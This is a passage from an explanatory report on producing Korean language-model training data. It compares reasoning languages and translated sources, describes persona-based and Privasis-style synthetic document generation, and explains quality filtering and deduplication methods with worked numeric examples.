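| Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

The mixture scored highest in five of the six comparisons. English led by 3.1 points in the other, Kanana's maths test. Each score comes from a single run, so that lead and the mixture's narrow wins on KMMLU-Redux could be chance. Reasoning only in Korean roughly halved the maths scores, a drop too large to be chance. It did slightly better than English only on Kanana's test of Korean language and culture.

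According to the researchers, English reasoning loses details when the model mistranslates the question, and the errors accumulate as it drifts from the original wording. Reasoning in Korean avoids this but makes less use of skills the model learned in English. They designed the mixture to avoid both problems. If the joint lab includes reasoning problems in its release, writing them entirely in Korean could reduce their value.

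### Where translated problems helped most

The same study contains strong evidence in favour of translation. Son and colleagues trained the two base models on one kind of question at a time to find out what each contributed. They used 50,000 examples of each kind (37,000 for science), plus 3,000 exam questions to teach the answer format. Training on problems translated from OpenThoughts, the English reasoning dataset, raised the maths scores to 55.8 for Gemma and 57.4 for Kanana. The best result from any Korean source was 38.8 for Gemma and 41.1 for Kanana.

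On HAE-RAE Bench, the translated problems even led to higher scores than everyday Korean questions did, by 54.9 to 54.2 for Gemma and by 74.6 to 69.1 for Kanana. Korean exam questions were the better source for KMMLU-Redux, which itself consists of Korean exam questions. The scores for the translated problems exactly match the "mixed" rows in the table above, so the comparison of reasoning languages probably used translated questions too.

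Most scores fell when the team added more everyday questions, so it left these questions, the most conversational part of Yi-Sang, out of the final 260,000. The team had collected Korean questions partly to make models better at everyday language. The researchers acknowledge that their nine tests may not cover what models learn from such questions. For example, none of them requires a model to write a natural message to a friend.

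The quality of the translation model also mattered. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the OpenThoughts problems after translations by GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash made training unstable. Those three were capable models, so a translation that reads acceptably may still not work as training data.

### Translation at trillion-token scale

Translated questions for post-training are a small part of a model's training data. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used translation to produce pretraining data. They translated about 155 million English documents from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's cleaned corpus of web text, into 36 languages, for a total of about 4.8 trillion tokens. The languages are mostly European and do not include Korean.

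The researchers trained small models on the translations and compared them with models trained on ordinary web text in the same languages. In five languages (Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish), the models trained on translations needed about 72 percent fewer tokens to reach the same average score. With equal amounts of training, they scored about 15 percent higher. Idahl and colleagues warn that translation may not have caused any of these gains, because the English source had passed a stricter quality filter than the web text. Many of the tests were also translated from English, so they favoured models trained on text with an English frame of reference.

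The results on fluency conflict. An AI judge compared the models' sentence continuations in five languages and rated models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on original text. Human raters made 482 blind comparisons in six languages and preferred the models trained on original text in five of the six. The researchers call the human results preliminary because some languages had a few dozen ratings at most.

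The clearest evidence of harm comes from Norwegian. Models trained on original Norwegian text were better than models trained on translations at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they stayed ahead throughout training. They also scored higher on average across 33 Norwegian tasks. But the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English common-sense and science tests.

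Kunz tested the effect on language more directly by training very small models on English text machine-translated from 24 other languages. The models were compared by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 12 is like choosing between 12 equally likely tokens. On news text, the model trained on original English scored 11.8, and the best model trained on translations scored 13.3. With enough data, models also learned English grammar better when the source language resembled English. Korean grammar is very different from English grammar, so training on text translated from English into Korean may work less well than the results for Danish or Dutch suggest.

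### When translation harms and when it serves

A translated question does much less damage than a translated answer. Son and colleagues computed the training penalty only on the reasoning and the answer, so their models received the translated OpenThoughts problems as input but were not trained to write them. The answers came directly from Qwen3-32B.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reports that a Norwegian model became less fluent in Norwegian when trained on answers machine-translated into Norwegian than when trained on the same answers in English. The researchers trained the model on these sample answers before a final round of reward-based training. It ended up with a fluency score of 91.0 with the translated answers and 94.2 with the English ones. Pretraining likewise gives a model practice in writing whatever translationese the corpus contains.

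Translation therefore works best for questions whose answers are the same in both countries, such as those in mathematics, programming and much of medicine. The developer can translate the question and have a model write the answer in Korean. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports better results when a model rewrites the translated questions to sound more natural than when the plain translations are used. But rewriting for style doesn't adapt a question about American law to Korean law.

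Translation is a poor source of training data on Korean law, local customs and everyday conversation, because both the facts and the wording have to be Korean. The joint lab could also add most on these subjects, since developers can already translate many English maths problems. A generator model could write samples directly in Korean, but it would need reliable information about Korean life, and instructions varied enough that the characters in its stories don't all speak in a newsreader's formal style.

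## How can realistic documents be generated from limited information?

In Jie's paraphrase, Kim Hyun-woo's lab plans to generate realistic documents from limited information and then refine them. The lab has not published its method, and "limited information" is vague, but two of Kim's earlier projects suggest what it might mean. Nemotron-Personas-Korea, which Nvidia released in April 2026, uses official statistics to produce short descriptions of invented Koreans. Privasis, from February 2026, starts from little more than a first name and produces letters, medical notes and other private documents in English. Kim is the first-listed author of both, but the lab may choose a different method.

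Both systems address the tendency of language models to repeat themselves. A model asked for 10,000 customer queries with no other information keeps returning to the same few imaginary customers, according to NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, which explains how the company builds its persona sets. Giving the model a different person or situation each time produces more varied text. The difficulty is coming up with a million believable people and situations.

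### From official statistics to an invented person

Nemotron-Personas-Korea contains 1 million records, each about one invented adult aged 19 to 99. Each record has seven short descriptions of the person: one each on work, family, food, travel, sport and the arts, and a summary. Nvidia counts each description as a persona, for a total of 7 million. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, count the 1 million records.

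Each record also has twelve demographic fields, such as age, province and occupation, and six fields on the person's background, skills, goals and interests. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026) lists the main sources: the national statistics service, the Supreme Court (for names), the National Health Insurance Service and the Korea Rural Economic Institute. Naver Cloud also contributed data.

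Drawing each field separately from national averages would produce impossible people. NVIDIA's example is a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. To avoid this, the company uses a probabilistic graphical model, a set of linked probability tables. The program draws one attribute at a time and makes each depend on some of those it has already drawn. 안 (2026), in *Nemotron-Personas와 한국 synthetic population*, a presentation from Seoul National University, illustrates the idea with a chain of seven tables:

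P(region) × P(sex | region) × P(age group | region, sex) × P(age | age group, sex) × P(marital status | sex, age) × P(education | sex, age) × P(field of study | sex, age)

The vertical bar means "given". P(sex | region), for example, is the proportions of men and women in the region that the program has just drawn. This chain illustrates software that Nvidia has published, but the Korean model is proprietary and covers more attributes, so its links may differ.

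Separately, the program draws scores for five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The program converts each score into a label and a sentence, because a language model works better with "generally reserved" than with the number 41. A language model then writes the six fields on background and interests, and writes the descriptions in a second pass. For the Korean set, Nvidia used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google.

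### One record, from statistics to training sample

The following record is invented, but its percentages come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, the documentation for a larger edition with ten descriptions per person.

Suppose the program has drawn a 67-year-old woman in Saha-gu, a district of Busan. It next chooses her household type. In the dataset, 45.7 percent of people aged 65 to 69 live with only a spouse, so the program picks a random number between 0 and 100, and anything below 45.7 puts her in that group. It then draws a name that suits her sex and year of birth, in this case Kim Young-sook, the most common full name in the dataset. She works as a building cleaner, and her extraversion score is 41, which counts as low.

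Gemma receives these facts and writes the descriptions. The one about food might read 김영숙 씨는 비 오는 날이면 옆집 친구와 파전을 부쳐 먹는다 ("On rainy days, Kim Young-sook fries pajeon with her friend next door"). The low extraversion score could explain why she cooks with only one friend. A survey of food consumption was among Nvidia's sources and may have guided some descriptions, but population tables don't connect rain with these pancakes, so Gemma would have to have learned that connection in training. The statistics therefore determine whom the text is about, while most of the knowledge of Korean life comes from Gemma.

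For most kinds of training, a developer must first turn the description into a sample. One way is to give it to a model and ask for a question the person might have. Kim Young-sook might ask 제가 올해 예순일곱인데 독감 주사 공짜로 맞을 수 있나요? ("I'm sixty-seven this year. Can I get a flu shot for free?"). Another model then writes the answer to complete the sample. South Korea offers free flu shots to people aged 65 and over, so the answer is yes. That rule isn't in her record, so the model must have learned it in training or the developer must supply an official document that states it.

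A persona can also shape the answer. Hugging Face's tutorial gives a model the profile of a Korean health worker and asks when to get a flu shot. Its example of a good answer uses suitably polite Korean and directs people to a public health centre (보건소) for a free vaccination, while the example without a persona relies on American or global guidance. These examples illustrate the intended effect and are not measured results.

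Nvidia already produces training data in this way. It used Japanese personas to generate conversations and instructions for a Japanese version of Nemotron, which is probably the closest precedent for the joint lab's project. For another model, Nemotron 3 Super, one language model played a user with a persona from the American set while a second played an assistant with software tools. According to 안, Nvidia reported that this process produced about 1.5 million varied examples of tool use. One persona can be used to generate many samples, so the lab would not need a new persona for each of its million samples.

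### How closely the invented population matches the real one

Song and Hong divided adults into 204 groups by sex, province and six age bands, then compared each group's share of the dataset with its share of the population. Half the sum of the absolute differences, called the total variation distance, was 1.81 percentage points against the resident register for April 2026 and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The dataset's share of women over 60 in Busan, or of any other combination of these groups, can therefore differ from the register's by at most 1.81 points. That is about the margin of error of a survey with 2,900 respondents.

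The match is much worse for occupations. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared combinations of attributes with official figures and found large gaps:

| Group | Nemotron-Personas-Korea | Official figures or estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Women among craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Women among managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
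| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Young men on active military duty | 1.1% | 26–29% |

(The last row covers men aged 19 to 25 in the dataset and 19 to 22 in Bae's estimate.)

Nvidia acknowledges one likely cause in its documentation. The model treats sex, income, education and field of study as separate influences on a person's occupation and leaves out their combined effects, so it can't represent, for instance, an engineering degree that leads men and women into different jobs. Bae could not determine whether this assumption, Gemma or the settings of Nvidia's software produced the excess of women in male-dominated jobs. The figures for graduates come from a survey of recent graduates, which might explain part of that gap, but the gap widened when Bae looked only at people aged 23 to 26 in the dataset.

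Having too many female forklift drivers in the dataset would do little harm to a model's Korean. The shortage of conscripts matters more, because military service is normal for young Korean men. Training samples based on these personas would include very few questions from soldiers about leave, pay or what to do after discharge. The dataset also has nobody under 19, so a model can't learn from it how schoolchildren talk. Bae considers it suited to varying instructions and adapting models to Korean, but advises against using it to estimate facts about the Korean workforce.

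### Privasis: from a first name to a document

Personas are short, but Jie's account of the lab's plan refers to documents. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated documents that average 527 words. They wanted data for privacy research, where real material such as therapy notes and bank letters can't be shared. They used no real documents as examples. Their program started with a first name from a US government list, and a language model added a surname, citizenship, contact details and an event in the person's life.

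The remaining steps are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose the lab ran the pipeline in Korean and used Kim Young-sook's record as the profile. (Nobody has reported combining the two systems in this way.)

1. **Record type.** A language model lists specific kinds of document that might contain information about her, and the program picks one at random. Here it is a complaint to the management office of her apartment building.
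2. **Background.** The model suggests five situations, and the program again picks one. The ceiling is leaking for the third time in June.
3. **Format.** The model describes ten possible structures and tones. The program picks a short note, polite but tired.
4. **First draft.** The model writes the note. The instructions ask for exact dates, places and quantities. They also forbid some of the shortcuts that models take, such as dating everything to the 15th of the month or using 12345 as a reference number.
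5. **Revision.** The model rewrites the draft up to three times, and the program decides each time whether to keep the new version.

The random choices matter because a model's most obvious suggestion is usually the same each time. If the model listed ten record types, there would be 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 ways to get from this one woman to a finished document.

The first draft may still be bland: 천장에서 물이 샙니다. 빨리 고쳐 주세요 ("Water is leaking from the ceiling. Please fix it quickly"). A revision might be 화요일 밤부터 현관 두꺼비집 옆으로 물이 떨어져요. 6월에만 벌써 세 번째예요 ("Since Tuesday night, water has been dripping next to the fuse box in the entrance hall. It's already the third time in June alone"). The revision is more convincing because it has details that a real tenant would mention.

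### Choosing between two drafts

A language model acts as judge and compares the new draft with the current one for realism and specific detail. Kim and colleagues found that repeated revision made the documents resemble one another, so they added a second consideration, the effect on the variety of the whole collection. The program accepts a new draft only if this score is above 0.5:

S = α × (judge's score) + β × (Vendi score with the new draft − Vendi score with the current draft)

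The weights α and β set the relative importance of quality and variety. The program calculates the two Vendi scores by adding first one draft, then the other, to a random pool of documents it has already accepted.

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced, estimates how many completely different documents would be as diverse as a given collection. A hundred identical documents score 1, and a hundred unrelated ones score 100. To compute the score, software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the similarity of every pair on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For n documents, this produces an n-by-n table. The software divides every entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues, n numbers that add up to 1. One eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0 if the documents are identical, while all the eigenvalues are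 equal if the documents are unrelated. The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the sum is over the eigenvalues λ.

For two documents with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a reader can work through a decision by hand. The threshold of 0.5 in this example comes from Kim and colleagues, and the other numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the pool contains one accepted document, another complaint about a leak. The current draft has a similarity of 0.5 to it, which gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a Vendi score of 1.75. The revision is more detailed but also closer to the accepted complaint, with a similarity of 0.8 and a Vendi score of 1.38. Let both weights be 1, and let the judge give 1 point when it prefers the revision. Then S = 1 + (1.38 − 1.75) = 0.63, and the program accepts the revision. If the similarity were 0.9, the Vendi score would fall to 1.22 and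 S to 0.47, and the program would keep the current draft even though the judge preferred the revision. In a pool of several hundred documents, one draft would usually change the Vendi score less, so β would have to be larger to have the same effect.

To find out which parts of the pipeline matter, Kim and colleagues generated 500 records with each of four versions:

| Version | Vendi score (higher = more varied) | Average similarity (lower = more varied) | Variety of word pairs (higher = more varied) |
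|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 57.3 | 0.322 | 0.890 |
| No revision | 53.2 | 0.324 | 0.885 |
| Revision without the Vendi term | 50.1 | 0.354 | 0.863 |
| No separate choice of record type and format | 39.4 | 0.408 | 0.905 |

Choosing the record type and format in advance made the biggest difference. Revision without the Vendi term left the collection less varied than no revision at all. The researchers describe the full pipeline as significantly more diverse than the version without revision, but the average similarity is almost the same in both. A fairer reading is that the Vendi term lets the program add detail without losing variety.

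The version in the bottom row has the greatest variety of word pairs, but its documents are the most alike in meaning. A developer who checked only word variety would have picked the most repetitive version as the best.

### The 1.4 million documents

The finished collection has 1,414,871 records. About a fifth concern health, and government and business account for about 13 percent each. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 68 percent of the records, and LG's Exaone 3.5 wrote 7 percent. Kim and colleagues used several models partly to keep the records from all sharing one style. The records have an average of 39 labelled details each, such as a clinic's name or the date of an appointment. In training data, those labels could serve as an answer key, so that a question about the date of an appointment, for example, would already have a known answer.

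The researchers compared five parts of Privasis with human-written datasets on similar subjects:

| Subject | Human-written dataset | Average similarity, human / Privasis | Variety of word pairs, human / Privasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | MIMIC-III hospital notes | 0.654 / 0.321 | 0.900 / 0.872 |
| Government | GovReport | 0.354 / 0.347 | 0.813 / 0.865 |
| Media and communications | Enron emails | 0.331 / 0.320 | 0.897 / 0.877 |
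| Business and finance | Finance Tasks | 0.679 / 0.353 | 0.566 / 0.864 |
| Law | Text Anonymization Benchmark | 0.670 / 0.352 | 0.747 / 0.863 |

Privasis has the lower similarity in every row and uses a wider vocabulary within short passages. The hospital notes and the Enron emails have more varied word pairs, although the paper's text describes Privasis as ahead on that measure too. The comparison also favours a collection that mixes many kinds of document. MIMIC-III consists of notes from a single hospital, while the health part of Privasis ranges from therapy sessions to billing. The small differences from GovReport and Enron probably better indicate how Privasis compares with ordinary human writing.

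In a blind test, seven people judged whether each of 128 synthetic records from Privasis and 128 human-written ones was natural and coherent. They approved 113 of the synthetic records and 111 of the human ones. With samples this small, the true approval rate for Privasis could be anywhere from about 6 percentage points lower than for human writing to 10 points higher. The result rules out a large difference, at least in English.

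The invented people are less convincing as a population. Women make up 59 percent of them, South Asian is the most common ethnicity, and East Asians are under-represented. The program drew ages evenly, so an 85-year-old is as likely as a 40-year-old. Without population statistics, the generator's biases determine much of the mix. The joint lab could avoid this in a Korean version by taking its profiles from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, as in the example of the leaking ceiling.

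### How many drafts a million documents need

About 94 percent of attempts finished without a technical error. Kim and colleagues then removed 69,306 records: 66,894 with fewer than 64 words, 1,180 about people under 18 and 1,232 with other defects. If the published figure of 1,414,871 is what remained, the program made about 1.58 million attempts and had about 1.48 million records before these exclusions. Roughly 90 percent of attempts would then have produced a record that was kept.

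At that rate, a million documents would require about 1.12 million first drafts. With three revisions of each, the model would write about 4.5 million drafts in total.

These exclusions are a minimum for the joint lab, because none of them concerns the quality of the language or the truth of the content. Privasis controls quality by comparing two drafts and keeping the better one, so a document whose drafts are all poor still ends up in the collection unless a later filter removes it. Kim's remarks about filtering suggest that the lab intends to be stricter.

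Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Generating 10,000 records with GPT-4.1 cost about $900, so a million would cost about $90,000 at that rate. If the lab discarded nine of every ten documents, a million usable ones would cost about $900,000, or 0.3 percent of the $300 million collaboration. Kim and colleagues say GPT-OSS-120B offers much better value. These figures support Kim's statement that generating data is not the hard part.

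### Natural Korean, true facts and individual people

Kim and colleagues tried their pipeline in Korean and Chinese, using Exaone, GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model Qwen3. Native speakers found the results coherent, varied and appropriate to context, and the researchers concluded that the pipeline can be applied directly to other languages. They don't report any ratings or the number of records or reviewers, so this was more of a spot check than a test. Coherent Korean can also be unnatural, as in GPT-4o's version of an everyday sentence, which sounded like a news bulletin.

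The judge could make this problem worse, because an AI model may well rate a stiffly formal complaint as more realistic than a tenant's casual one. Jeong and colleagues found that AI graders also often confuse Korean's polite speech levels, so a Korean version of the pipeline would need a separate check on verb endings.

The pipeline has no general check on facts either. Its acceptance formula has terms for quality and variety but none for truth. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 search the web for real people behind 1,000 of the invented profiles, and it found none. That check protects privacy, but an invented tenant's letter can still misstate the law. If Kim Young-sook's note said that her landlord must repair any leak within 48 hours under a particular article of the Civil Act, the judge would probably reward the article number as a specific detail, whether or not the article existed.

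Legal errors may be acceptable in private letters, since real people also get the law wrong, but they would be a serious fault in a document meant to explain Korean tenancy law. To produce that kind of document, the lab would have to give the generator the statute and check the result against it. The "limited information" would then be a small set of reliable documents, which neither Nemotron-Personas-Korea nor Privasis started from.

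Accurate statistics also don't guarantee believable individuals. They establish how many women over 60 live in Busan, but the generator determines what those women are like. NVIDIA instructs its models to "avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences" and to express a person's heritage through customs instead of naming it. A model could easily follow the second instruction by giving every older woman the same customs. Song and Hong cite earlier research in which models made members of a group more alike than real survey respondents are.

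Bae's audit found too many women in jobs that men dominate, the opposite of what stereotyping would produce, but it did not examine whether the descriptions were culturally plausible. The dataset includes thousands of women over 60 in Busan. If Gemma had described nearly all of them as frying pajeon in the rain, the population figures would be just as accurate. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the descriptions of people who share an age group, sex and district.

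## How are poor, repetitive and duplicate samples removed?

Filtering text takes very little computing power. In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) scored 211 million web pages for about $2.50, or roughly one cent per million. Generating a million documents with GPT-4.1 would cost about $90,000, based on Privasis's costs. The extra effort that Kim Hyun-woo expects from filtering is therefore probably human work, because people have to define good Korean, write software to filter for it, and check what the software removes. At one minute per sample, one person working full-time would need about eight years to read a million samples.

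Jie lists three aims: accuracy, diversity and removing duplicates. The lab has not said how it will pursue them, so the methods here come from other projects, most of which clean web pages.

### Rules that remove broken text

The simplest filters are fixed rules. The *KORMo* team discarded Korean web pages with fewer than 10 or more than 10,000 words, pages where more than a quarter of the words contained only digits or symbols, and pages that kept repeating the same eight to ten words. The telecoms company KT uses an eight-stage filter for Korean web pages, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). Rules like these would also catch a synthetic draft in which the generator model kept repeating one sentence.

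Word-count limits designed for English can be too strict for Korean. The sentence 비 오는 날에는 파전이 생각난다 has five words if a program splits it at the spaces, while its English translation, "On rainy days, pajeon comes to mind," has seven. A ten-word minimum could therefore remove a good exchange of text messages.

Punctuation rules do more damage. Many developers delete every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, because the text of menus and buttons on web pages rarely does. This also deletes lines from ingredient lists, such as 쪽파 한 줌 ("a handful of scallions") in a recipe for pajeon.

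*Beyond Line-Level Filtering for the Pretraining Corpora of LLMs* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a less destructive version of line-level filtering, developed at Seoul National University. The program counts how many of about 20 million documents contain each line. In Korean, a line found in up to three documents counts as distinctive, and a line found in more than 50 counts as highly repetitive. The program keeps runs of distinctive lines, along with short stretches of repeated lines between them. For example, it keeps the heading 재료 ("Ingredients") in the middle of a recipe, even though the heading appears on many pages. A second filter keeps lines without punctuation if they stand between lines that have it, up to a limit of 15 lines in Korean and three in English.

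The researchers trained models with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters on Korean web text after different kinds of filtering:

| Lines removed | Tokens left (billions) | KorQuAD (written answers about a passage) | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 0.2 | 53.7 |
| Repeated lines | 206 | 6.5 | 61.5 |
| Repeated lines and lines without punctuation | 93 | 0.1 | 62.3 |
| Repeated lines, new method | 158 | 7.9 | 62.1 |
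| Both, new method | 102 | 3.9 | 63.2 |

The ordinary punctuation rule removed more than half of the remaining tokens and almost eliminated the model's ability to write short answers, yet the average score on the other tests rose slightly. A developer looking only at that average would have kept the rule. The new method's smaller advantages are less certain because the team trained each version only twice.

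Synthetic documents don't have cookie notices, so the joint lab would need this filter mainly for any web pages it uses as source material. It could start from Seoul National University's *Thunder-LLM Training Toolkit*, which has about 40 functions for cleaning Korean data, and from the line filter's code, which is public.

### Small language models that score text

Rule-based filters can miss unwanted pages such as casino advertisements. To catch them, many developers use KenLM, a simple language model that counts short word sequences and runs on ordinary processors. They usually train it on Wikipedia and discard pages with high perplexity, meaning pages whose wording the model predicts poorly. This method can still miss well-written advertisements.

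Kim, Ha and colleagues added a second model. They trained a "good" KenLM on scientific papers and textbook-style writing, and a "bad" one on tweets and spam. Their score combines the two:

S = 0.7 × z(good) − 0.3 × z(bad)

Each z is how many standard deviations a page's perplexity is above the average for that model. A lower S is better. Suppose a casino advertisement has z(good) = −0.5, because it is well written, and z(bad) = −2, because it closely resembles spam. Its score is −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25. A textbook passage with the same z(good) but a z(bad) of 1 scores −0.35 − 0.3 = −0.65, so the filter ranks it well ahead of the advertisement.

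To test the method, the researchers kept only the best-scoring 30 or 60 percent of pages and checked how many of the pages that an AI had rated highly for educational value remained. On average, the good model alone kept 81.3 percent of them, and the two models together kept 89.2 percent. Adding the second model raised the processing time from 37 to 65 minutes.

They tested only English, and they lacked the resources to train a language model on the filtered text to see whether the model improved. Their idea of quality also doesn't suit the joint lab's needs. One of the passages they considered rightly removed is a chatty anecdote about a girl who tells a relative that she doesn't need help. A Korean version of the filter would give a low score to a text message from Busan such as 비 오는데 파전 묵으러 갈래? ("It's raining, want to go and eat pajeon?"), which uses the dialect word 묵으러 for "to eat" instead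 of the standard 먹으러. The message looks unlike a textbook and a lot like a tweet, and the formula would count both against it.

### Classifiers and AI judges

A developer can train a classifier on examples of good and bad documents instead of counting word sequences. Naver Cloud first tried a classifier designed to find educational English text. On Korean text, it often accepted poor documents and rejected useful ones outside the school curriculum, according to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026). Naver's Korean collection includes many game guides, consumer reviews and travel guides.

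The company then trained a classifier on Korean examples. The classifier correctly sorted FineWeb2 documents into good and bad 86.9 percent of the time, up from 69.0 percent for an earlier Korean classifier. An AI model produced some of the labels, so the figure partly measures agreement with that model.

AI judges are large language models that read a document and give it a score. Running them on every document is expensive, so developers often have a judge score a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate it. Trillion Labs, a Korean startup, had a model from Alibaba's Qwen family rate a million documents per language from 0 to 5. Its classifier reached an F1 score of 0.734 against the judge's ratings, according to the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025). F1 combines the share of a classifier's selections that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds, and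 a perfect score is 1. The startup then kept the top half of its non-English documents. The classifier's errors add to any the judge made.

The judge's instructions can also introduce foreign standards. The KORMo team translated English instructions for rating educational value and had another Qwen model apply them to about 400,000 Korean web pages. Most of the pages scored 0. Those scores may be fair ratings of educational value, but natural Korean writing that teaches little, such as a neighbour's story about frying pancakes, would also score badly.

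An AI judge may also rate text like its own more highly, especially if the same model writes and grades the samples. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese-English model, describes cleaning most of the training data with rules to avoid bias from models. KORMo offers weak evidence from Korean. The team built four classifiers from different sets of examples, and the two with more synthetic text among their "good" examples selected worse training data on average. But most of the best classifier's lead came from one sentiment test, where the model trained on its selection scored 77 and the others scored between 54 and 63.

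Jeong and colleagues found that the judges also have trouble with Korean speech levels, so a high score doesn't guarantee that friends in a sample speak to each other as friends would. The lab could have Korean readers rate a few thousand samples, then check how often the judge agrees with them on each kind of text. That would take far less time than reading everything.

None of these methods reliably catches factual errors. Suppose two drafts answer Kim Young-sook's question about flu shots. One reads 만 65세부터 무료예요 ("It's free from age 65"), and the other gives the age as 70. They are equally fluent, and a rule, KenLM or a quality classifier would treat them almost identically. A strong AI judge might catch the wrong age, but comparing each answer with the official document is safer. For a maths problem, a program can often check the result.

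### Diversity and the cost of strict filters

Privasis includes the Vendi score in its acceptance rule to encourage variety as it generates documents. Later filters can reduce that variety because they tend to remove the same kinds of text everywhere.

The best evidence comes from English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream American English than African American Language, a variety with its own grammar. They also examined C4, a large web corpus whose developers removed pages containing words on a block list. By their count, this removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that software had identified as African American Language. The software made many mistakes, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the gap is large. The study did not cover Korean, but filters that favor textbook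 prose could treat the dialects of Busan or Jeju similarly.

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes building speech recognition for three Kenyan languages, warns that excessive filtering can erase dialects and rare terms. It recommends keeping difficult but valid examples and having native speakers settle doubtful cases.

Strict filtering can improve a model even when text is scarce. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared training once on a large, lightly filtered German collection with training several times on a small, high-quality selection. The small selection produced better models at every size tested, and the model kept improving even after seven passes. The researchers expect the approach to work in other languages but have not tested this.

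These findings are compatible because a benchmark made of exam questions doesn't test whether a model knows how people in Busan talk. The joint lab has less reason than most developers to accept losing that knowledge, because unnatural Korean is one of the problems it set out to solve. Naver filtered less strictly, setting its Korean threshold to remove clearly bad documents rather than keep only the best. Another option is to filter each type of text separately, so that text messages are compared with other messages and not with encyclopedia articles.

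Short texts need particular protection. In one Korean project, filtering and deduplication removed 83.59 percent of the samples but only 40.13 percent of the text, according to *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025). The remaining samples were therefore about 3.6 times as long, on average, as those in the original collection. Longer samples suit developers who need long documents, but much everyday Korean consists of short messages.

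### Near-copies and paraphrases

A program can find exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each text and looking for matching codes. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. A common one is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements in the two sets combined. For Korean, each text's set can contain all of its three-character sequences.

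Take these two sentences, ignoring the spaces:

- A: 비 오는 날에는 파전이 생각난다 ("On rainy days, pajeon comes to mind")
- B: 비 오는 날이면 파전이 생각난다 ("When it's a rainy day, pajeon comes to mind")

Each sentence has 13 characters, which form 11 three-character sequences. Sentence A begins with 비오는, 오는날, 는날에 and 날에는, while B begins with 비오는, 오는날, 는날이 and 날이면. They share seven sequences: 비오는, 오는날, 파전이, 전이생, 이생각, 생각난 and 각난다. Together they have 11 + 11 − 7 = 15 distinct sequences, so the Jaccard similarity is 7/15, or 0.47.

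A Korean reader would call these the same sentence, but 0.47 is far below the thresholds of 0.8 or 0.9 that developers often use. The text is so short that changing two characters affects four of its 11 sequences. The same change would hardly matter in a long document.

Comparing three-character sequences can miss a paraphrase. 빗소리를 들으면 부침개가 먹고 싶어진다 ("When I hear the rain, I feel like eating savoury pancakes") paraphrases sentence A but shares no three-character sequence with it, so their similarity is 0.

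Software can catch a paraphrase by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that the Vendi score also uses to represent a text's meaning. It calculates the cosine similarity of two such lists, or vectors, by multiplying them number by number, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose the first number stands for rain and the second for food. If sentence A is (0.6, 0.8) and the paraphrase is (0.8, 0.6), both vectors have length 1, and the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings.

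Software that compares embeddings can also flag different statements as duplicates. The two answers about flu shots would probably have very similar vectors, and the software might delete the correct one, so a developer should check the facts before removing duplicates.

A million samples form about 500 billion pairs, so developers avoid comparing them all. MinHash uses a function that turns each three-character sequence into a number, and keeps only the smallest number from each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. With 100 functions, sentences A and B would match on about 47. The program then compares in detail only texts with many matches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current method that searches for exact copies, then uses MinHash, and then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one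 text into the other. To gain speed, the developers accept that this method removes some texts that aren't duplicates.

Nvidia sells hardware for this work and offers software, NeMo Curator, that runs on it. NVIDIA's *Trillion Labs Cuts Data Prep From Days to Hours* reports that the Korean startup cut a job on 1.7 trillion tokens of Korean data from 24 hours on ordinary processors to 3.4 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and that Korean accuracy improved by 5 percent with 100 billion tokens of curated data. This is Nvidia's own account of a customer's success, and it doesn't name the test or the model used for comparison, or explain what "5 percent" means. The speed claim is more plausible, and the Naver report confirms that another Korean developer uses NeMo Curator. But the joint lab has only a million samples to process, so faster chips would save it little time on deduplication.

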